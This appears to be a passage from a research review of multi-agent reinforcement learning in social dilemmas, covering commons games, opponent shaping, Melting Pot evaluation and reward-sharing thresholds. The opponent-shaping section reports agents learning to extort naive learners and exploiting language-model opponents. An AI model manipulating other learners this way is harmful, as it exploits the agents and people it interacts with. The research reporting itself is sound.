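*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) showed that a norm with no direct benefit can help agents learn to follow and enforce norms. The agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous but caused harm only after a delay. The researchers compared three versions of the game: one with no taboo, one with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and one with taboos on both the poisonous berry and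 a harmless one. Agents could recognise and punish others that broke a taboo.

Agents learned to avoid poison better when eating it was taboo. Adding a pointless taboo raised their overall returns further. It gave them more practice at punishing violations, and agents learned to comply only after others had learned to enforce.

The poison harmed the agent that ate it, so each agent already had a selfish reason to avoid it. Agents ate it because they failed at credit assignment, and punishment helped because it came sooner than the harm. Sanctions can therefore improve behaviour even when agents have no temptation to defect, so their success does not prove that greed was the problem.

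### Taking turns at a fishery

In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) left the agents' rewards entirely selfish. Between 2 and 64 agents fished from a common stock, and each chose an effort between 0 and 1 at every step. Each agent observed only its own last effort and catch, except in one condition, where it also observed a number that cycled through a fixed sequence, like the days of the week, and was unrelated to the fish.

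The danger of collapse follows from the model's equations. Let S be the size at which the stock settles when nobody fishes. If N agents all fish at full effort, they take a fraction N/(2S) of the stock per step. Whatever is left, x, then grows to

x e^(1 − x/S).

When the stock is very small, regrowth multiplies it by about e (2.72). The fishery therefore survives only if the agents leave more than 1/e of the stock, about 37%, which requires S to exceed roughly 0.79N. If S is 0.5N or less and every agent fishes at full effort, they empty the fishery in one step.

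Danassis and colleagues trained the agents with PPO for up to 5,000 episodes and repeated each simulation eight times. An episode lasted at most 500 steps and ended early if the stock collapsed. With the signal, agents avoided collapse over a range of stock sizes that was 46% wider on average. Their total catch rose by an average of 258%, although much of this average comes from settings where agents without the signal soon ran out of fish.

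In one group of four, two agents fished on the first and third signal values and the other two on the second and fourth. In a pair with three signal values, the agents took turns on two of them and mostly rested on the third, which gave the fish time to recover. A comparable group of four without the signal also found a sustainable policy, but all four agents fished all the time at about 40% effort. This arrangement is harder to learn in large groups, where each agent has to adjust to many others that are also experimenting.

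The objection that cooperation was built in does not apply here, because the signal carries no instruction and the agents could have ignored it. It is less clear how much temptation they overcame. In the group of four, S was about 1.6. If two agents fish at nearly full effort and a third joins them out of turn, they take about 95% of the stock at once, and later growth cannot make up for the loss. When the fishery is this fragile, a patient agent has a selfish reason to wait its turn.

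When fish were plentiful enough to survive everyone fishing at full effort, the signal eventually improved the total catch by less than 10%. We would expect this if the signal helps agents coordinate but does little to reduce their incentive to take slightly too much. When Danassis and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, DDPG, they found no sustainable policy in any setting, with or without the signal.

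### A planner that divides the resource

An institution can change the consequences of defection without changing what people care about. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026), an outside planner decides how to divide what a community produces. The community is a network of fifty individuals with an average of four neighbours each. Each individual has a pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to the pools around them, the contributions grow by half up to a limit, and the result is distributed to the pools' members.

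The individuals learn by imitation rather than reinforcement. Each compares its latest payoff with a random neighbour's and is more likely to copy the neighbour's choice if the neighbour earned more. An individual needs a minimum stock of resources to cooperate.

Simple rules for dividing the pools fail for different reasons. When shares are equal, defectors receive as much as contributors, and cooperation falls to nearly zero. When shares are proportional to contributions, about half the population cooperates, but inequality is severe, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. Defectors receive nothing under this rule, so they soon become too poor to contribute, even if they would otherwise copy a successful cooperator. A stronger incentive to cooperate would therefore not help them.

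The planner, a neural network whose reward was the population's average wealth, did better. In networks with a few highly connected individuals, nearly everyone cooperated by the end of 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. But the planner needed hand-written rules to imitate early in training. Seven of eight runs succeeded with three such rules, while none of eight succeeded without any, and average cooperation in those runs was 5%. One of the three rules, taken from earlier research on a planner for human players, shifted between equal and proportional shares depending on the state of the pool. No run succeeded without that rule.

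The planner also did less well on two of the four types of network when Oin and colleagues tested it on new examples for 20,000 steps. They then fitted a simpler rule to its decisions, and this rule kept performing well on all four types. It mostly divides resources in proportion to what people contribute. It shares more equally around wealthy, highly connected individuals, and also where local resources are low, to keep people out of poverty. In pools around people with few connections, it sometimes lets the central member keep more. On the networks with a few highly connected individuals, inequality under this rule was about the same as under full cooperation with equal shares.

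### Groups in which some agents lack the trait

Most of these experiments give the new motive or information to every agent. In real groups, only some agents would have it, and a method that works only when everyone adopts it lets any member exploit the rest by abandoning it.

Jaques and colleagues ran a limited test of this kind in their first version of influence rewards. Only some agents received the influence reward, and the others learned from their ordinary rewards. The groups still improved, so not every agent needs the influence reward.

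McKee and colleagues trained agents with different social value orientations together. These agents learned policies that worked better, and in a wider range of situations, than those learned in uniform populations. According to Wu's summary of the work, altruistic agents could raise the group's total reward, but they also effectively supported the consumption of selfish agents, which made rewards less equal.

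The payoff diagrams in *SocialJax* show how few selfish agents it takes to exploit the restraint of cooperators, who left plenty of apples in each patch. On the open Harvest map, a single selfish agent severely reduced everyone else's returns by taking the last apples that the others had left. On a map with two separate rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do such damage, because a lone defector that had emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

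Concern for others can also be selective. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) rewarded agents for the gains of chosen neighbours in a social network. Some agents valued all their direct neighbours, while others valued only those with whom they formed a closed triangle. These preferences changed how often agents fired at one another in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup, and agents in similar positions changed in similar ways. Agents that value only certain neighbours may therefore cooperate with them while still competing with everyone else.

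The researchers acknowledge that uniform groups are a limitation of the altruism-and-fairness method. Its agents also tend not to punish free riders, so a selfish newcomer would probably do well among them. In the gossip experiments, every agent likewise had a stake in its reputation. The time-out beam might still restrain an agent that did not care about its reputation, but Wu did not test this.

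In the fishery, an agent that could not see the signal would do the most harm when fish are scarce, which is also when the signal helps most, because one extra agent fishing at full effort can empty the water within a few steps. That agent would also lose its own future catch, so it might learn to fish gently all the time while the others took turns. The planner requires the least of individual agents, which need no concern for the group and only have to notice which of their neighbours are doing better.

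## Agents that take each other's learning into account (2017 to 2026)

Independent learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually end up defecting against each other. An agent that could foresee how its partner will adapt might notice that cooperating now makes the partner more cooperative later, which would give it a selfish reason to cooperate. Researchers call this kind of learning opponent shaping, and call an agent that ignores its effect on other learners naive. Shaping doesn't change the game's rewards, so if shaping agents cooperate where naive ones defect, the rewards can't fully explain the defection.

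### One step of foresight

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method of this kind, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their long-run returns. A naive agent changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

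Here Δθ₂ is the learning step that the agent expects its partner to take next, ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η is the partner's learning rate. For small steps, the LOLA agent follows

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive gradient. The second multiplies what the agent gains when its partner's policy changes by the agent's influence on the direction of that change. (The full derivative has a further term, which Foerster and colleagues leave out.)

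In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, this foresight makes no difference. The agent would gain 3 for each unit of extra cooperation by its partner, but the partner's gradient remains −1 whatever the agent does. The second term is therefore 3 × 0, and both agents still learn to defect. With other payoffs the partner's gradient may vary with the agent's behaviour, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it is always negative.

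Now suppose that the agent can respond to the past. It cooperates with probability a if its partner cooperated in the previous round and b if the partner defected, while the partner still cooperates with a single probability q. Ignoring the first round and discounting, the agent cooperates with an average probability of b + (a − b)q. The partner loses 1 for each unit of its own cooperation and gains 3 for each unit of the agent's, so it earns

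V₂ = 1 − q + 3b + 3(a − b)q

per round. The partner's gradient is now 3(a − b) − 1, so the partner gains by cooperating more once a exceeds b by more than 1/3.

Each act of cooperation lowers a naive agent's payoff by 1, so the agent reduces both a and b and never deliberately creates this gap. For a LOLA agent, the second term adds 3η(3 − a + b) to the gradient for a and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for b. If all three probabilities start at 0.5, the total gradient is 9η − 0.5 for a and −9η − 0.5 for b. When η is above 1/18, a rises and b falls, so the agent begins to reward cooperation and punish defection.

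The experiments largely matched this calculation. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents in a repeated game that gives each agent −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Naive pairs averaged −1.98. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sample games, LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17.

### Coins

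In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating takes a single move. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich had designed the game of Coins to pose a similar dilemma in a gridworld, where an agent has to walk to a coin to collect it. One agent is red and the other blue. A red or blue coin appears at a random place, and when an agent picks it up, another appears. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.

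If both agents take every coin they can reach, each gains 1 for every coin it takes and loses 2 for half the coins its partner takes, so both average zero. They do better if each takes only coins of its own colour, because then neither loses anything.

Naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately, while LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time. Those LOLA agents could read the parameters of their partners' neural networks, which a competitor would be unlikely to reveal. When agents had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour, the figure dropped to about 60%.

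A coin of the collector's own colour adds 1 to the pair's total reward, and a coin of the other colour subtracts 1. The drop from 80% to 60% in own-colour coins therefore cuts the pair's reward by two thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2 per coin. Foerster and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the estimated policy, since many settings of a network produce the same behaviour.

### Extorting a naive learner

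An agent that can steer its partner's learning can steer it towards an unfair outcome. In the calculation above, if the agent cooperates 40% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects, the partner's gradient is 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. A naive partner therefore gradually learns to cooperate in every round. It then earns 1.2 per round, barely more than the 1 from mutual defection. The agent earns 3.6, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating fully.

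The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies of this sort in 2012. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues found that agents trained to shape naive learners discover similar strategies by themselves, even if they start out always defecting. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), shapers exploited every type of language-model opponent they met. They averaged 0.98 per round in matching pennies, a guessing game in which a win is normally worth 1 and two perfect players would average zero.

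The usual reply is that the victims are still better off than they would be among other naive learners. Foerster and colleagues' figures for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma support this:

| Agent's reward per round | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive agent | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A naive agent gains 0.45 when a LOLA agent replaces its naive partner, although the LOLA agent gets the larger share of the improvement. The reply does not apply to matching pennies, where the partner loses whatever the shaper wins. The table also shows that an agent does better using LOLA whether its partner is naive or also uses LOLA.

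Meulemans and colleagues found that extortion can be a step toward cooperation. They took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other, and the agents became cooperative. An extorter has to reward cooperation a little, or its victim would not learn to cooperate, so when two extorters meet, each has a reason to cooperate more. Neither can hold the other to an unfair bargain, because extorters do not adjust their policies from one episode to the next the way naive learners do.

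Cooperation required training with both naive learners and other shapers. Meeting naive learners teaches an agent that its behaviour affects what others do later, which steers it away from plain defection. Meeting other shapers then steers it away from extortion. In a mixed group, even agents that began as pure defectors learned to cooperate, but in a group of only shapers, all ended up defecting because none could watch another agent learn.

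This also explains why LOLA works and when it doesn't. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's actual policy. After one or a few simulated learning steps, that learner still resembles the partner, so the agent in effect trains against a naive learner and a fellow shaper at once. When Meulemans and colleagues raised the number of steps to 20, the simulated learner no longer resembled the partner, and the two agents tried to extort each other and both earned little. Mixing the ordinary gradient back in improved the outcome.

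### Cleanup with two players

LOLA requires an agent to calculate how its own policy changes its partner's learning step. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this calculation by giving the agent's policy a history that spans many episodes, so it can observe its partner learning. The naive partner updates after each episode, while the shaping agent updates only at the end of the sequence and counts rewards from later episodes as consequences of what it did in earlier ones.

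Whether agents learn to cooperate can depend on how a shaping method assigns credit across a batch of games. A naive learner usually plays B games in parallel and averages over them before it updates its policy. A single action in one game therefore has only about 1/B of the influence on the update, but the updated policy then affects all B games. M-FOS, an earlier shaping method, gives too much weight to the current episode and too little to this later effect. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a mixed group trained with M-FOS fell into defection, while one trained with a method that corrects this weighting learned to cooperate. Both groups had the same rewards and neural networks, so the defection came from an error in how the agents learned.

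The researchers then tried CleanUp-lite, a small version of Cleanup. Two agents share a grid of 20 squares, with a river along one side and an orchard along the other. On each step, a new patch of dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35. An apple appears with probability 1 − P/3, where P is the number of dirt patches, and none appear when P is 3 or more. Each game begins with at least three patches. An agent cleans a patch by walking onto it and gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple. It can also fire at its partner, and a successful shot freezes the partner for five steps.

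Shaping agents trained against naive learners in three quarters of their games and against one another in the rest. They earned more together than agents trained with M-FOS or with a version of the new method that ignored the batch. They also divided the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often. When they trained only against naive learners, they got their partners to do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than the naive partners of agents trained with the other methods.

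CleanUp-lite lacks some of the difficulty of Cleanup. Dirt appears about once every three steps, so one agent can roughly keep up with it, whereas in the standard game waste builds up faster than a single agent can clear it. The naive learners also started as copies of trained agents, because untrained ones would have learned too slowly. The experiment therefore tests how agents that already know how to clean settle who does it, but not whether agents would discover cleaning in the first place.

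### Advantage alignment in Commons Harvest

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a change in one quantity. An agent's advantage A_i(t) measures how much better its prospects are after the actions at step t than they are on average in that situation. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage alignment replaces A_i(t) with

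A_i(t) + βγ [ Σ γ^(t−k) A_i(k) ] Σ A_j(t).

The sum in brackets runs over all earlier steps k and measures how well things have gone for the agent so far. The last sum runs over the other agents and measures how good the current actions are for them. The weight β sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +1 for its partner, and βγ is 1. If the bracket is 2, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent becomes more likely to do its partner this favour. If things have gone badly and the bracket is −2, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, so the favour becomes less likely. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way behaved much like tit-for-tat players.

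The formula explicitly includes the other agents' advantages, so it partly resembles social value orientation, which builds in concern for others. But Duque and colleagues derive the term from self-interest, by assuming that the other agents maximise their own returns and choose an action more often the more it benefits them. Unlike an altruist, the agent also turns against its partners when it has done badly.

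In a bargaining game, agents trained with PPO on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but selfish PPO agents exploited them. Agents trained with advantage alignment also cooperated with each other, and they resisted exploitation by a player that always demanded the maximum. One drawback of advantage alignment is that an agent must estimate the other agents' advantages during training, which requires information about those agents' rewards.

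The largest test was Commons Harvest Open, with seven agents and six patches of apples. In training, five copies of the current policy shared the map with two earlier versions of it. In the evaluation, five copies faced two greedy agents. Duque and colleagues picked the best of ten trained policies, which scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a heavily trained baseline scores 1. None of the comparison methods, which included PPO with individual and with summed rewards, scored above 0.94. The method's typical score is probably lower than 1.63, since that was the best of ten results.

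How the agents achieved this depended on β:

| β | Typical behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | eat apples as fast as possible | greedy harvesting |
| 1 | guard one patch, fire at intruders, harvest it with moderate restraint | best score against greedy agents |
| 2 | move around the map and leave some apples in each patch | highest group reward, but greedy agents exploit it |

The winning policy resembles the armed agent in Perolat and colleagues' commons game, which protected apples by keeping others away. The policy closest to shared restraint did poorly once greedy agents joined the group. In the derivation, β is how strongly the others' choices depend on their returns, but here the researchers set it by hand, so the amount of restraint depends partly on a number the agents do not learn.

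### Inferring the partner within an episode

All these methods need a special component, such as a model of the partner's learning step or a division into fast and slow learners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that a varied set of partners is enough. Their agents play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma and base each move on the episode so far. In half of its training episodes, an agent plays against another learning agent. In the other half, its partner follows a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has.

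To do well against so many strategies, an agent has to work out within the episode how its partner behaves and then adjust. This adjustment plays the role of naive learning, although the agent's network stays the same until the episode is over. It makes the agent open to extortion, and the network's slower training gives its partner time to learn how to extort it. Weis and colleagues checked the steps separately:

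1. They trained agents against the random strategies alone. These agents learned to identify a strategy and respond well to it within an episode.
2. They froze such an agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two of the extorting agents against each other. Both became more cooperative.

In the full experiment, agents learned to cooperate under two training methods. One of them, ordinary actor-critic training of independent learners, usually leads to defection, so the range of partners explains the cooperation.

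Two variations support this. The agents learned to defect when the researchers either removed the random strategies or told the agents at the start who their partner was. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to adapt during the episode, so its partner has nothing to shape. Better information rarely makes both players worse off, and this result would be hard to explain if the original defection had come from incompetence.

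The evidence so far covers only two players in one matrix game. When the actor-critic method trained two extorting agents against each other, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues suggest that their results point to a scalable route to cooperation for large AI models, which already adapt to what they have just seen and train on varied data, but they did not test such models.

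### Dependence on the rest of the group

If shapers cooperate with each other only when the training pool includes naive learners or random strategies, then their cooperation depends on the mix the designer chooses. Meulemans and colleagues used three naive partners for every shaper in their experiments. Companies that train their agents separately would have no obvious way to agree on a mix, and each might prefer that the others provide the naive learners.

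The best mixture also varies from game to game. *Leading the Pack* (2023) extended shaping to larger groups and varied the number of shapers. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, the group's total reward peaked when about a third of the players were shapers. In the Snowdrift game, where only one player has to cooperate, additional shapers helped because they coordinated on which naive learner to exploit. They did not help in a Stag Hunt or a tragedy of the commons, both of which require a majority to cooperate.

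Foerster and colleagues considered whether shaping would lead to an arms race, with each agent trying to anticipate the other's anticipation. They gave one agent a second-order version of LOLA, which assumes that its partner uses ordinary LOLA. Against an ordinary LOLA agent, it earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 it would have earned by using ordinary LOLA. This suggests that an agent would not gain by starting such an arms race, but they left open whether an opponent that searched more widely for weaknesses could exploit LOLA.

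### The cost of larger groups

LOLA needs second derivatives that link an agent's parameters to those of every other agent it wants to shape, so the calculation grows with the number of agents and the size of their networks. The method of Meulemans and colleagues avoids these derivatives but needs much more play. In the CleanUp-lite runs against naive learners, a single training sequence, in which one partner learns once, took 204,800 steps (100 episodes of 64 steps in 32 parallel games) in a game with two agents and 20 squares. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) also extended shaping to long games in which cooperating takes many actions, using an evolutionary algorithm to search for policies.

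Advantage alignment is the most convincing answer to the objection that these methods take too much computation. Each additional agent adds one term to a sum, and the Commons Harvest experiments took 24 hours on one graphics processor. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes it as scalable to complicated games with more than two agents.

The drawback of this saving is that the formula multiplies the agent's past gains and losses by the combined advantage of all the others, without tracking who caused them. If one neighbour strips an agent's patch, the added term favours actions that hurt the group as a whole, including the neighbours that held back. This problem cannot arise with two players, because only one other agent could be responsible. Seven agents still did well in Commons Harvest, perhaps because guarding a patch directs the punishment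 at whoever enters it.

Researchers have tested the methods on different games with different baselines, so it is also hard to say which handles groups best. *SocialJax*, which could provide a common test, includes methods that change or share rewards but none that shape other learners.

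## Unfamiliar partners and the strength of a dilemma (2021 to 2026)

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers tested agents with the partners they had trained with. A group can do well in such a test even if its members have learned to cooperate only with one another. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced a collection of games that tests agents with strangers. They compare the problem to the one facing a self-driving car company, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic.

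### A test with strangers

Melting Pot calls the map and rules of a game the substrate. The agents under test, called the focal population, may train together in the substrate for as long as the researcher likes. They then play with the background population, agents that Leibo and colleagues trained separately and kept hidden. A scenario combines a substrate with a particular mix of focal and background agents. No agent learns during a scenario, and the score is the average reward of the focal agents.

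One scenario uses an open map of Commons Harvest with sixteen players. An apple regrows with 2.5% probability per step if at least three other apples are within two squares, 0.5% if there are two, 0.1% if there is one, and never if there are none. Ten focal agents share the map with six background agents that strip the patches and often fire the time-out beam. To do well, the focal agents have to leave enough apples for regrowth and use the beam to keep the background agents away from the patches.

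Leibo and colleagues gave the background agents extra rewards to produce the behaviour they wanted, and sometimes used a short program to combine several learned behaviours. One of their agents in Cleanup, for example, cleans the river only while others are cleaning. They also included a "universalization" test, in which every player is a copy of the same focal agent.

The first version had 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles. It also reports three training runs for each type of agent on each substrate, whereas the 2021 results come from a single run each.

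### How group-rewarded agents lose to strangers

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning methods. They used each method once with selfish agents, which received their own rewards, and once with group-rewarded agents, which received the group's average. Each agent trained for a billion steps. On the open Commons Harvest map, the average reward per focal agent was as follows, with ranges covering the three methods:

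| Companions | Selfish | Group-rewarded | Moving at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only each other | 16.1 to 16.3 | 51 to 66 | 30 |
| Two greedy strangers | 16.1 to 16.2 | 16 to 25 | 10 |
| Six greedy strangers | 15.9 to 16.7 | 5.5 to 13 | 2 |

Group-rewarded agents playing among themselves did three to four times as well as selfish agents doing the same, but they did worse than selfish agents when six of the sixteen players were unfamiliar, greedy agents. They had learned to leave apples on the ground and had never needed to defend them. The selfish agents earned about 16 in all three cases, presumably because they stripped the map so fast that the other players made little difference. Among themselves, they earned only about half as much as agents that moved at random, which gathered apples too inefficiently to exhaust them.

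The ranking reversed on a map where walls let one agent defend a room full of apples. Selfish agents earned 51 to 99 among themselves, while group-rewarded agents earned only 17 to 28. An agent that controls a room benefits from its own restraint, as in the 2017 commons game, so it doesn't need a group reward to protect the apples. A group reward may even make restraint harder to learn, because an agent's reward then depends mostly on what happens in other rooms.

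In Cleanup, selfish agents earned nothing among themselves, while group-rewarded agents earned 37 to 189. When three free-riding strangers replaced three of the seven players, the group-rewarded agents' reward fell to between 3.5 and 28. The best group's reward also fell from 189 to 13.5 on the universalization test, in which all seven players are copies of one agent. This group had probably divided the work between cleaners and harvesters. Seven copies of either would earn little, because cleaners eat few apples and no apples grow without cleaning.

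The selfish agents in Cleanup were bad at free-riding. In one scenario, three focal agents joined four strangers that cleaned almost all the time, so the best choice was simply to eat apples. Selfish agents trained with one of the methods earned 92, while their group-rewarded counterparts earned 380. An agent trained directly on this scenario for its own reward earned 723. The selfish agents did poorly for lack of skill, since they had seen almost no apples during training and had little opportunity to learn how to collect them.

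Across all the games, group-rewarded agents scored lower on average than selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues conclude that to succeed, agents must balance selfishness and concern for others depending on whom they meet. Their main score leaves out the effect on the strangers. They measured this separately and found that strangers usually earned more when playing with group-rewarded agents.

### What a contest score measures

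A public contest followed in 2023. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a later analysis of the entries, the organisers rescaled each entry's average reward so that the worst Melting Pot 2.0 baseline scored 0 and the best scored 1. Entries could score outside that range.

This puts different games on a common scale, but agents can score high without cooperating. In the 2021 results, selfish agents had the highest reward in the scenario with six greedy strangers, so an entry scored on that range could have come close to 1 by stripping the map of resources. *Beyond the high score* combines each entry's scores with a description of the cooperative abilities that the scenarios require, to estimate a profile of the entry's abilities and check how well such profiles predict its scores.

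*SocialJax* reports that every academic team in the contest shrank the images its agents saw, reducing each square of the map from 64 pixels to one. Without this reduction, training in Melting Pot takes a great deal of time or more than a thousand processors.

### Faster games and measures of behaviour

*SocialJax* contains nine games, mostly adapted from Melting Pot 2.0, that run on a graphics processor. A single copy of Cleanup runs at about 1,100 steps per second, slower than the original's 2,700, but 4,096 copies in parallel reach about 610,000. Overall, training is at least 50 times faster. A billion steps of Coins takes under three hours, versus about 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the software. This makes it practical to repeat an experiment often enough to tell a typical result from an unlucky run.

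Each game also has a measure of behaviour besides reward. In Commons Harvest it is the number of apples left on the map, in Cleanup the number of river squares cleaned, and in Coins the number of coins collected in the agent's own colour. PPO agents trained on individual and common rewards differed greatly in their returns, as described earlier, and also in their behaviour:

| Game and measure | Individual reward | Common reward |
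|---|---|---|
| Open Commons Harvest, apples left | 0.9 | 24 |
| Cleanup, squares cleaned | 9 | 110 |

The selfish agents in Cleanup cleaned a little, but not enough to make apples grow, so their return was zero and did not show that they had cleaned at all. Behavioural measures can also mislead. In Coop Mining, where gold requires several miners and iron only one, agents that shared part of their rewards mined less gold than selfish agents (204 against 298) but had a higher return (741 against 446).

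### How much of its reward an agent can keep

A common reward makes every agent value the others' rewards as much as its own, which may be more than cooperation requires. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, worked out how little sharing would be enough. In the simplest version, all n players agree before the game that each will keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. If player i earns Rᵢ in the game, it ends up with

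Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + [(1 − s) / (n − 1)] Σ Rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other players. The self-interest level is the largest share that players can keep with cooperation still being the best choice for each of them, whatever the others do. A low level means a hard dilemma. By the researchers' definition of a social dilemma, cooperating always raises the group's total, so the level cannot be below 1/n, the point at which each player simply receives an equal part of that total.

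With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), reward exchange gives a player:

| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 4(1 − s) |
| Defect | 4s | 1 |

Cooperating is better than defecting against a cooperator if 3 > 4s, and against a defector if 4(1 − s) > 1. Both conditions simplify to s < 3/4, so cooperation is dominant when players keep less than three quarters of their rewards. At exactly three quarters, they are indifferent. At s = 0.7, for example, cooperating earns 3 instead of 2.8 against a cooperator and 1.2 instead of 1 against a defector.

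The two thresholds coincide here because greed and fear are equally strong. The thresholds differ in the four-player extraction game from the beginning of the report, where each player takes either 11.5 tokens or 18.4. If the other three hold back, taking 18.4 raises a player's earnings by about 4.8 and lowers each of theirs by about 2.0. The player then prefers to hold back only if it keeps less than about 29% of its earnings. If the other three overharvest, the threshold is about 73%. The self-interest level is the lower figure, so greed determines how much the players must share.

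Unlike guilt or envy, reward exchange only redistributes what the players earn in the game, so self-interested players have a reason to agree to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract that takes effect only if both players sign raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3. But the contract has to be binding, so the game is no longer non-cooperative in the game-theoretic sense. Willis and colleagues don't specify how the contract would be enforced, but they mention legal contracts and reputation as possibilities.

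Researchers also studied agreements in which each player can give different shares to different players. Whether a dilemma gets harder as the group grows depends on who affects whom. In some games, a large group must share almost everything, while in others the right pattern of transfers keeps the required sharing from growing with the group.

### Levels for Commons Harvest and Cleanup

Nobody can calculate the self-interest level of a gridworld from a payoff table, so in 2025 Willis and colleagues estimated it by training:

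1. Train selfish agents in a gradually growing group, as described earlier for Cleanup.
2. Continue training these selfish agents while lowering the share of reward that each keeps.
3. Find the share with the highest total reward, then take the largest share whose total is not statistically worse.

They deliberately started from selfish groups. If sharing makes even these agents cooperate, it is probably enough to move a group out of an established pattern of defection.

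In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents preserved the apples, but groups of five to seven stripped them. In a larger group, each agent bears a smaller part of the later loss. The full groups of seven then responded to reward exchange as follows:

| Share kept | Commons Harvest, total reward | Cleanup, total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
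| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps 29% of its reward gives about 12% to each of the others, so it values another agent's apple at about 40% of its own. An agent that keeps 25% values another's apple at half its own. The equivalent value in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma is a third, so the gridworlds are only somewhat harder when judged by how much an agent must value each partner's reward.

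The result for Commons Harvest is fairly clear because the total almost doubles between a share of 0.33 and one of 0.29. Cleanup improves more gradually, and its estimate depends on the significance threshold. Its total at 0.29 was about 10% below its best total, with a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, so they counted the total at 0.29 as worse. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate would move up to between 0.29 and 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest.

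The estimates also depend on where training starts. New groups whose members had previously trained only alone learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the estimated level, although they took longer. It may therefore take more sharing to stop overharvesting in an existing group than to prevent it in a new one.

*SocialJax* tested reward exchange in its own versions of the games. The columns show how much each agent valued another agent's reward relative to its own:

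| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest, walled rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

The best result in Cleanup came at a weight of 0.5, where each of the seven agents keeps a quarter of its reward. This is in line with Willis and colleagues' estimate. But a weight of 0.25, which lets agents keep 40% of their rewards, already gave a higher return than a common reward. If matching a group with a common reward counts as full cooperation, as Willis and colleagues propose when they set out their method, the level in this version would be at least 0.4. Open Commons Harvest differs in the other direction. *SocialJax* looked for the smallest weight that reached 95% of the best return in that game, and only a fully common reward did.

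In Cleanup, agents with a weight of 0.5 cleaned about as many squares as agents with a common reward (107 against 110) but collected almost twice the return, so the extra reward did not come from more cleaning. This fits Hughes and colleagues' warning that a common reward can make agents lazy. Willis and colleagues saw a similar shortfall in Commons Harvest, where even the best groups of seven collected less than one agent did alone. Agents with a common reward had no conflict of interest, yet their group would have earned more if six of them had stayed out of the way while the seventh harvested, so they must have failed to coordinate.

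### Do the games measure what they claim?

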